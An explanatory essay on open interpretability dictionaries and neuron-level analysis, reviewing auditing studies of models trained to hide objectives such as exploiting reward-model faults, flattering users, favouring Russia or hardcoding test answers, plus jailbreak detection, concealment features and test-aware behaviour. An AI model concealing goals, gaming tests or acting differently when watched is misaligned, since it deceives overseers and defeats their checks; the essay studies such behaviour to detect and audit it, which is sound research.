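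The researchers then applied Goodfire's public dictionary for the ordinary Llama model and looked at the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One was active where the model exploited a fault, for example by recommending a film or writing needless decimal places, and on the documents used to plant the objective. The public dictionary therefore contained a relevant feature, although Goodfire had trained it before this model existed.

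But the researchers knew the answer when they looked. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mostly to technical text, such as chemistry terms, and an auditor who judged it by that text might have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

The release led to the forum post *When Are Concealment Features Learned*, which builds on a comparison of 3,573 pairs of responses. In each pair, the model hides its objective in one response and confesses it in the other. Forty-three features were consistently more active during concealment. The post follows four of them through the stages of training, which was possible only because the replication's researchers published a version of the model from each stage. However, the two kinds of response also differ in wording. One of the four features is associated with stock self-descriptions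 and another with appreciative replies, so they may reflect how the model changes the subject rather than an intention to hide something.

Searching the labels for "deception" may not work any better. *NLAttack*, a project to test natural language descriptions of activations, reports that in earlier work by the same author, features with automatic labels for deception rarely became active when a model lied strategically.

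In 2026 Anthropic used the original Claude model again to test its natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. An AI agent investigated the model with different sets of tools. To win, it had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented faults in reward models, not just list the model's odd habits. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably raise the win rate in any set-up.

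SAEs had done better in an earlier experiment of this kind, in which agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on the planted documents but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the successful dictionary may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating passages. If so, public suites are at a disadvantage, because their publishers usually train them on general text and can't anticipate the modified models that users will want to audit.

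### A public dictionary on 56 models

AuditBench tests Goodfire's dictionary on a larger scale. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. The behaviours include flattering users and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent questions a model and then makes ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. The agent can always chat with the model, and the researchers add one tool at a time, running each combination 16 times per model. The SAE tool lists the most active features on 50 general questions, after another language model filters out lists that look like noise.

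With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to 52–58%. They use a second model to write many varied prompts, such as ones that make the target continue a raw piece of text or write the user's next message. None of the three reads activations. The dictionary helped little on any type of model.

The dictionary did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 run out of 16 with chat alone and in 8 out of 16 with the dictionary. In the dictionary runs, features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. If the dictionary made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would arise less than 1% of the time. But the benchmark makes 56 such comparisons for the dictionary alone, so one large gap could easily be luck. The agent's line of questioning is better evidence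 that the features helped. Three other tools did better on this model, with 14 or 15 successes out of 16.

In another case, the agent didn't use a good clue in the dictionary. The model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. The dictionary listed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a stronger agent might get more from the same features.

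This is a poor result for dictionaries, but it also shows how releasing them helps researchers. Because Goodfire had already published an SAE for a 70-billion-parameter model, Sheshadri and colleagues could test it without training their own.

### Simple probes were better at detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a task that matters outside interpretability, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts used new kinds of jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model past its safeguards. Others only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous prompt.

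The researchers expected dictionaries to do well on the new prompts because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples.

A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B was almost perfect, including on new kinds of prompts. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training prompts. One using about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new kinds. Training the dictionary further on chats closed only about half the gap.

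The team also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and these also did significantly worse on the new prompts. The dictionary had therefore lost some of the relevant information, which is probably part of the cause. The toy dictionary described earlier loses information when it rebuilds (3, 1) as (3, 0), so a probe trained on its reconstructions cannot detect a property that depends on the second number.

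Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested probes on a wider range of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* On average, linear probes (logistic regression on the activations) beat probes on SAE features in every condition they tried. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, so the researchers also tested whether adding them to a set of standard methods improved overall performance. They found no consistent gain.

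In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe a recurring pattern in which SAEs looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. This is a reason to doubt some earlier successes, of which they list three: removing bias from a classifier, finding misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and stopping a model from writing regular expressions, which are search patterns used in code. Each study examined one example in detail, and the studies varied in how carefully they compared SAEs with simpler methods.

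*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that compares SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and other ways of steering a model. It reports that even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

### Discovery and detection

One reply to these results is that detection is the wrong test for a dictionary. A dictionary needs no labelled examples, so it might reveal a problem nobody had thought of, which a probe can't do.

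Smith and colleagues doubt that SAEs will transform interpretability, but still expect them to be useful for exploring puzzling failures. For example, they used SAE features to quickly discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their training set differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The linear probes could have learned this pattern instead of harmful intent, so removing it from the data may have helped them outperform the SAEs. However, Kantamneni and Engels found that simple methods gave similar results to SAEs when used to detect accidental patterns and poor-quality data.

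A probe can't find something nobody has thought to label, as noted in the reply. But Goodfire's dictionary added little when used to audit a model for an unknown behaviour, which is also a discovery task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a more impressive discovery with a different tool, natural language autoencoders. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. They used the autoencoders to read its activations and found signs, well before it switched languages, that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language. This led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The result is a good argument for unsupervised tools, though both the tool and the model were internal to Anthropic.

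### Qwen-Scope's uses in product development

The *Qwen-Scope* report demonstrates four ways to use dictionaries in developing models.

Open dictionaries have been used to steer models. When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, researchers found a highly active feature for Chinese and suppressed it, after which the model answered in English. Amplifying another feature made a model continue a modern story in classical Chinese. The researchers chose these two examples as illustrations and don't report how often such steering works.

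Dictionaries can also help developers choose benchmarks. Let F(A) be the set of features that are active on at least one question in benchmark A. The share of A's features that benchmark B also covers is

overlap(A, B) = |F(A) ∩ F(B)| / |F(A)|

GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems and MATH is a set of competition problems. MATH covers 63% of GSM8K's features, but GSM8K covers only 10% of MATH's. The team concludes that a developer who already uses MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss.

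It also used features to estimate how redundant each of 17 benchmarks is, meaning how few of its questions would be enough to rank models correctly. The estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with results from testing 26 versions of a model. Part of this agreement may come from benchmark size, because both measures tend to rise with the number of questions, though there are exceptions such as a benchmark with 26,529 questions and fairly low redundancy.

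The third use is preparing data. To detect toxic text, the team picked features that were active more often on toxic examples than on clean ones, and flagged any text that activated at least one of them. In English, this method had an F1 score above 0.90. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of toxic texts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The same features worked fairly well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. The team presents this method as an alternative to training a classifier, but doesn't compare it with a linear probe, which did best in Google DeepMind's tests.

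The team also used features to decide which new safety examples to write. It looked for safety-related features that the existing examples never activated, had language models write prompts and replies for them, and kept the examples that activated the intended feature. Qwen3-8B scored 77.75% on a safety test after training with 4,000 real safety examples and 4,000 generated ones. It scored 71.75% with 8,000 real examples and 78.75% with 120,000.

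That score averages performance on harmful and harmless prompts, and the gain over 8,000 real examples came entirely from the harmless ones. The new model wrongly refused 20.5% of harmless prompts, down from 34.5%, so most users would prefer it. But it isn't any harder to misuse, since harmful prompts succeeded 24% of the time, up from 22%.

### Using features in training

The fourth use, changing how models are trained, is the most relevant to the capabilities worry. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good answers, but it gives no direct signal against drifting into the wrong language. The Qwen team therefore adds a penalty to the training loss:

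L = L_imitation + λ Σ max(0, f_s − α_s)

The term f_s is the score of feature s, one of the features for the unwanted language, before the top-k rule removes low scores. The term α_s is that feature's average score on text in the language the model should be using. If the average is 0.5 and the score is 2, the penalty is 1.5λ. If the score is below average, the penalty is zero. Training changes the model's own parameters, so the corrected model runs without the dictionary.

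The table shows the percentage of answers that contained an unwanted language after training on 210,000 examples. The team compared the penalty with ordinary fine-tuning and two other methods, one of which used reinforcement learning.

| Model | Unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Better of the two other methods | Feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
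| Qwen3-1.7B | Russian | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The penalty did best in every row, but its lead was small for Chinese in the larger model. With a smaller training set, reinforcement learning was slightly better for Russian in that model. The fault was already rare, so the improvement affects fewer than 1 answer in 100. Some general benchmark scores rose and others fell, by up to about three points. The penalty also reduces the fault without addressing its cause, whereas Anthropic's researchers traced a similar fault to its source in the training data.

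The team needed a different approach for endless repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop. The features active during a loop are also active when a model properly repeats a question or a list of options, so suppressing them could damage normal behaviour. Instead, the team used the features to create bad examples for a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model writes a group of answers to each question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average.

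In a simplified case, a looping answer scores 0 and any other answer scores 1. Loops are rare, so a typical group of eight answers contains none. Every score then equals the average, and the model learns nothing about loops. If the team steers one of the eight answers into a loop, the average falls to 7/8 and the looping answer scores 7/8 below it, which gives the model a strong signal to avoid loops.

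Repetition fell much faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models tested, the largest of which has 30 billion parameters. Scores on MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, also improved. The largest model's score rose from 76.6% to 82.4%, compared with 77.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The improvement may be because a model stuck in a loop never reaches an answer. Scores for following instructions fell slightly in all three models.

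### How much this supports the capabilities worry

These experiments show that dictionaries can improve models, so c, the amount by which they bring forward more powerful AI, is probably above zero. But most of the gains come from repairing specific faults. The team had first tried, without success, to use steering to produce better training answers. Steering couldn't produce correct answers to problems that need several precise steps of reasoning, and it could make the text less fluent. It was much better at causing a known bad behaviour than at creating a new ability.

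The Qwen team could also have done all of this without publishing anything. Publishing adds to c only if other developers use the files or copy the methods. The files mainly help people who adapt Qwen models. The leading companies can already train dictionaries for their own models, so the published methods probably matter more to them than the dictionaries do.

The methods carry over to other models. The team tested its language penalty on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, which already had public dictionaries, so someone adapting one of these models could apply the penalty without training a dictionary.

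The safety benefits in the auditing studies are also small so far. On this evidence, both a and c are small for open dictionaries, and it isn't clear which is larger. A better investigator could raise a, and a better way of using features in training could raise c.

### A use in finance

Researchers in other fields have also used open dictionaries. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) used a Gemma Scope dictionary to study how Gemma 2 9B processes economic questions. General-purpose labels helped them little, so they had a language model write texts on 46 topics, such as monetary policy and risk aversion. They then assigned features to the topics that activated them most strongly and selectively. This left 7,278 of the dictionary's 131,072 features.

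Researchers have used features from open dictionaries to predict share returns from company news. Portfolios based on these features had a Sharpe ratio of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for portfolios based on the model's ordinary internal representations. The Sharpe ratio divides a portfolio's return above a safe rate by how much the return fluctuates. Trading costs would probably reduce both ratios, so the difference between them is more informative than their level.

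Here the features outperformed the activations they were computed from, the opposite of what Kantamneni and Engels found. Financial news may suit dictionaries unusually well. But a stronger baseline might also close the gap, as happened repeatedly in their experiments.

Chen and colleagues also compared prompting the model to be more cautious with steering a feature for risk aversion. They asked it to choose between two equally risky projects, one of which was worth more. The steered model always chose the more valuable project, but the prompted model chose the less valuable one once the prompts were strong enough.

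The researchers also report that prompts changed many unrelated features while steering changed far fewer. This is weaker evidence because they measured side effects with the same dictionary that supplied the steering direction, so adding that direction would appear to have fewer side effects than rewriting the prompt. The mistaken choice of project doesn't depend on the dictionary in this way, though it is hard to know whether a given prompt and steering strength correspond to the same amount of caution.

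### What would have happened without the releases

Some of this research didn't depend on a public release. Google DeepMind's team tested harmful-intent detection with its own dictionaries, Anthropic ran its auditing experiments with internal tools, and the Qwen team built the dictionaries for its own models.

The finance study is the clearest case of work that a release made possible. Its researchers work at business schools and universities, and without Gemma Scope they would probably have used ordinary representations or prompts. The open auditing studies are harder to judge. Their researchers had links to Anthropic and might have trained a dictionary for one layer of Llama or left SAEs out. AuditBench would have produced most of its findings without SAEs, because they were only one of its 13 tool configurations.

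A well-funded outside group can sometimes train its own artifact. The main stage of training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. A release saves a group this compute only if it would otherwise have trained its own.

Counting the papers that use a release can't show what groups would have done without it. The number of papers using Gemma Scope would rise even if each one replaced an equally useful paper on something else. Gemma Scope would speed up research if researchers found more confirmed problems with it than without it, for the same amount of work.

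A laboratory could test this before its next release. Suppose 40 research groups apply for early access to a suite, and the laboratory gives it to 20 chosen at random. The other 20 get the same model and an equal budget for any method they like. Two researchers from each group work for six months, for a total of 240 researcher-months on each side. All the groups look for planted and natural faults in the same models, and judges who don't know which groups had the suite check their findings.

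If the groups with the suite write 30 papers and confirm 12 faults, while the others write 20 papers and also confirm 12, the groups with the suite have written 50% more papers but found faults no faster. If they confirm 18 faults while the others confirm 12, they are working 1.5 times as fast. AuditBench already makes this kind of comparison with AI agents, which is cheaper than using human researchers and easy to repeat. With human researchers, the laboratory would have to run the trial before publishing the suite, because afterwards the comparison groups could download it too.

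## Whether common tools and benchmarks narrow research

A group that trains its own dictionary often still loads, labels and scores it with the same software as other groups. This saves a lot of work, but it could keep researchers on one method, because a rival method starts with no library, no website and no published scores to compare against.

Common tools can keep researchers on a worse method. Suppose researchers choose between methods by adding the value of each method's own merits to the value of its tools. If the old method is worth 5 + 4 = 9 and the new one 7 + 0 = 7, everyone keeps the old one, even though the new one would be worth 11 with equally good tools. Economists call this lock-in. How serious it is in interpretability depends on how much value tools add and how quickly new methods get tools of their own.

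### The software that makes artifacts interchangeable

SAELens is an open-source Python library for loading and training SAEs. The user names a release and one dictionary in it, and the library downloads the weights, converts them to a common form and records which model and layer they belong to. Neuronpedia gives each feature an address made up of the model, the dictionary and an index number. A program can use this address to retrieve the feature's label and example passages from the site. Circuit-tracer draws the same kind of graph from single-layer transcoders, with or without the skip term, and from cross-layer transcoders.

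The conversion matters because releases follow different conventions. Some SAEs subtract the decoder's offset from an activation before scoring it, while Gemma Scope's don't. Suppose the toy dictionary from earlier has an offset of (1, 0) and was trained with the subtraction. The activation (3, 1) should then become (2, 1), which gives scores of 2, 1 and 2.13, so d₃ is the strongest feature. Code that skips the subtraction gets 3, 1 and 2.84, so it picks d₁ and returns the wrong label without an error message.

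A common format reduces the code needed to benchmark SAEs. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) published more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, along with eight measures to score them. Writing separate code for each measure and design would take 7 × 8 = 56 programs. A common format requires only one converter per design and one program per measure, or 15. Adding an eighth design then takes one new converter instead of eight new programs.

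Methods that don't produce a numbered list of features fit this format badly, but the shared tools have started to support them. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words without a dictionary. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, and the original lens averages these tables over many positions in text. The new version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. The project released its code and trained lenses together with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. In the example above, releasing everything together is like raising s′ from 0 to 4 on the day a method comes out.

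### What SAEBench changed

Before SAEBench, researchers mostly judged a new SAE design by how accurately it rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues call these scores proxies, because nobody had shown that they predict whether a dictionary is useful. SAEBench's eight measures also cover how well automatic labels fit the features, whether the features separate different concepts, and practical tasks such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

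SAEBench found that gains on proxy metrics such as reconstruction don't reliably carry over to practical performance. For example, Matryoshka SAEs, whose dictionaries contain smaller ones, did slightly worse than other designs on the proxies, so a field that looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them. But they did much better at keeping concepts apart, and their lead grew with dictionary size.

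Google DeepMind later used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2. Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy worked on both the benchmark and Gemma Scope 2, so the benchmark may well have influenced the choice. In this case, a shared test seems to have moved the field away from a poor target.

A broader set of tests can also become a poor target. Developers who compete on SAEBench's eight scores will look for designs that raise them. Korznikov and colleagues found that near-random dictionaries did almost as well as properly trained ones on several common tests. SAEBench also mainly ranks SAEs against one another, so its top-ranked SAE could still be worse than a linear probe, as SAEs were in Google DeepMind's tests on harmful requests.

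### Do readable features steer better?

People often choose a feature for steering because its label is clear. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries with clearer features also steer better in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench and steering with AXBENCH's score, which runs from 0 to 2. A language model rates whether the steered text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall.

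The researchers compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. For every pair of dictionaries, one checks whether the more interpretable one also steers better:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Suppose three dictionaries, A, B and C, rank in that order on interpretability and in the order B, A, C on steering. The rankings disagree on the order of A and B but agree on the other two pairs, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are uncorrelated, and −1 means they are reversed.

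Across 90 dictionaries (4,005 pairs), interpretability and steering performance were weakly correlated, with a Kendall's τ of 0.298. Ignoring ties, the two measures rank (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs in the same order, or about 65%. Picking the more interpretable of two dictionaries therefore also picks the better one for steering about two times in three, compared with one in two when choosing at random.

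It is also stronger for dictionaries like the public ones. The table groups the results by the number of features active on each token, with 15 dictionaries in each row.

| Active features | τ | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Gemma Scope 2's dictionaries have a target of 10 to 150 active features, and Qwen-Scope's have 50 or 100, so the top rows are the relevant ones. But each row includes so few dictionaries that only the result for 50 active features is clearly different from zero.

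To find the features that steer best, Wang and colleagues then amplified each feature, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and kept the features with large changes. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the model. Some of this gain may be luck, because they tried several groups of features for each dictionary and kept the group that steered best.

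The paper's most striking result is a τ of −0.07 between interpretability and the percentage gain from selecting features, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.07. About 47% of pairs agreed, with an interval from 40% to 53%, so the result is consistent with no relationship. But the percentage gain is a poor guide to how well the selected features steer. If selection raises dictionary A from 0.20 to 0.40 and dictionary B from 0.10 to 0.25, B has the larger gain (150% against 100%), even though A steers better both before and after. This comparison is therefore not enough to support the paper's conclusion that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the most effective features.

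People using a public suite should test a feature's effect before relying on its label. Shared labels could mislead them, because the label is the first thing they see on the website and its quality only weakly predicts how well the feature steers.

### Are researchers stuck on the models with dictionaries?

Sharkey and colleagues observe that most interpretability papers study three families of models, which is consistent with lock-in. Researchers could test for lock-in by counting how many papers studied each model before and after its dictionaries came out, then comparing the change with the change for equally popular models without dictionaries.

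Individual papers suggest that free dictionaries are only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues trained all 90 of their dictionaries themselves, so they could have used any open-weight models of a suitable size. They chose two Gemma 2 models and one Qwen2.5 model, although Gemma 3 was already available. AXBENCH had used the same two Gemma models, which made its results easy to compare with theirs. The benchmark probably influenced their choice more than the free dictionaries did.

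Researchers may also keep using small, older models because experiments on them take fewer resources. In November 2026, the forum post *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) still studied GPT-2, a model from 2019. The project replaces each attention and MLP component with transcoders, including separate ones for the parts of attention that determine which tokens to attend to. That is much easier to try on a small model, whether or not anyone has published a dictionary for a large one.

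### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from basic SAE research after releasing shared tools for it, which suggests that such tools don't necessarily lock in the laboratories that make them. The team spent most of 2024 on SAEs, its leader, Neel Nanda, said in a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. It released the first Gemma Scope that summer, then published its negative results on harmful requests and changed direction.

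Nanda and other members of the team gave their reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025. They had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer models completely and were working on problems that matter directly for whether artificial general intelligence arrives safely. They chose problems that suited their skills and judged progress by measured results.

In the talk, Nanda gave an example from research on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He said ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless for this, but subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another had worked. If the toy model's activation is (3, 1) on a prompt that looks like a test and (3, 0) on one that doesn't, subtracting gives (0, 1), a direction for steering that can be found with two prompts and without a dictionary.

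Even so, the team released Gemma Scope 2 18 days after the post, hoping that outsiders would benefit. This is reasonable, because the team had other skills and tools to turn to. But it also means students on courses such as ARENA are learning on tools whose makers have moved on. If lock-in is a problem, it is more likely to harm newcomers than Google DeepMind.

### Reading neurons without a dictionary

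The case for dictionaries began with the belief that individual neurons are too tangled to read. Several groups challenged that belief in 2026.

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Each neuron i has a fixed direction, wᵢ, and an activation, aᵢ, that changes with the text. The formula looks like an SAE's decoder, but it has no reconstruction error because the directions are part of the model. Everyone who downloads the model also gets the same neurons, whereas training an SAE a second time might find different features.

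In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second value. The gate is close to zero unless the neuron's conditions are met. If the gate's input is 4, a second value of 2 gives an activation of about 7.9, while a second value of −2 gives about −7.9, and the neuron adds the opposite direction. Researchers call the positive and negative sides the neuron's two poles and describe each separately.

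Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*) found that MLP neurons can give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features. They used this result to trace circuits directly through neurons. The idea reached a much wider audience in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence.

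Some of that evidence came from Cammarata's own earlier research on InceptionV1, an image-recognition model. He and his colleagues found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They took it as a sign of superposition, in which a network that runs out of neurons stores unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now blames weak tools and faults in the model's architecture. When he retrained the model with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but didn't mix unrelated things.

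Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B found that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started could interpret 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He thinks many apparently mixed neurons developed by extending one concept to related ones. One neuron responded first to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

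Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what an auditor counts as one job and how many weak activations they include. An auditor who accepts "iy" and "do it yourself" as one job will report many more clean neurons than one who doesn't.

The November companion paper, by Tigges and colleagues, has firmer measurements from a different model, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the expert blocks selected for each token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%.

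They then had AI agents investigate neurons and write short descriptions, which they tested in three ways. First, a model given a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Second, when the researchers removed a neuron, substituting activations predicted from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage, though this test covered only strong activations. In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

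Random text is an easy comparison, though, because a vague description such as "cooking" would distinguish recipes from it even if the neuron responded only to baking. The test of predicted activations is better evidence, because a vague description would mispredict how strongly the neuron activates from token to token. Readers can also browse the neurons in Goodfire's online atlas.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, took a different approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by the texts that activate it, the neuron seems to mix unrelated topics, and the automatic description of what activates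 it doesn't mention John.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once no more than 1% of the time. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Getting a model to state a fact wrongly usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, which expresses them as tokens, so they could have missed contributions that have no single word.

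Most labels in public dictionaries also describe the text that activates a feature, so some features that look meaningless on Neuronpedia may have a clear effect that nobody has written down.

A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether neurons are useful for safety. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using their descriptions and outputs, without training anything. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. SAEs also usually detect less well than trained probes, and unlike neurons, they have to be trained separately from the model.

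### Objections to the neuron results

Other researchers were less impressed with Cammarata's essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture in a major way. He also thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

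Potts's criticism fits the October essay better than the measurements published in November. Hilton's figure is hard to check, but the worry behind it is sound. Descriptions of a million neurons wouldn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce one answer, and Cammarata accepts that this is an open question.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, raises a more specific problem, based on tests of 23 open models. The post fixes the allowed rise in loss at 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's paper, and measures how many neurons each model must keep. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rises:

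| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. Gemma Scope 2's transcoders for the same model are trained with a target of 10 or 100 active features per layer, or at most 6,200 across the model. By this count, a description in neurons is at least 46 times as long. The comparison favors the transcoders, because they probably raise the loss by much more than 2.9%. Even Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder changed a small model's next token half the time.

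This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' findings, because tracing one behaviour takes far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. It suggests that neurons are more practical for investigating a particular answer than for describing everything a large model does.

inneratom-ai also questions the 7.8% figure. Goodfire left one block of neurons, which processes every token, untouched and didn't count it. Counting it raises the share to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens into blocks, though the post hadn't yet tested this on Goodfire's model.

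Another forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), points out that these results depend on the text used to get them. It proposes testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and prompts with new patterns that a model must learn on the spot. Safety researchers care most about unusual behaviour, so a description that holds only on ordinary text is of limited use to them. Earlier tests on new text found the same weakness in dictionary labels.

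The connections between neurons may be harder to read than the neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson still take the standard view that neurons mix several features, but they also explain why even perfect features might not make a model readable. All parts of a model communicate through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. Suppose one neuron writes in the direction (1, 0) and a later one reads in the direction (0.71, 0.71). A researcher reading the weights would see a connection of strength 0.71 between them, even if the two neurons are never active on the same text and the model makes no use of the connection.

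### What existing dictionaries are still worth

If neurons are interpretable, dictionaries lose value mainly where they describe MLPs. Gemma Scope 2 has 20 dictionaries for an ordinary layer. For twelve of them, the eight transcoders and the four SAEs on the MLP output, neurons would then be an alternative that needs no training. The other eight describe the attention output or the residual stream, which have no such neurons.

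In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream, where they are short of space, but not into MLP neurons, because doing so everywhere would create too much interference. The argument is based on theory and toy models. If it is right, dictionaries should remain useful for the residual stream, and future releases should focus more on those and less on MLP dictionaries.

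Transcoders would still have one advantage, shorter explanations. An attribution graph with 50 features is easier to follow than one with 2,000 neurons. A fair test would give auditors both kinds of graph for the same planted faults and count the faults they find with each.

There would also be a case for sharing if researchers studied neurons instead of dictionary features. They would have no dictionary to train, but someone would still have to pay for the descriptions. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles, while a suite with 256,000 features for each of its 62 layers has about 16 million features to label. Groups could also combine their neuron descriptions easily, because the neurons are the same for everyone. The total cost may not fall as much as these counts suggest, since agents that run experiments on each neuron cost more per label than one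 model reading a list of passages.

### Did the field change course anyway?

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

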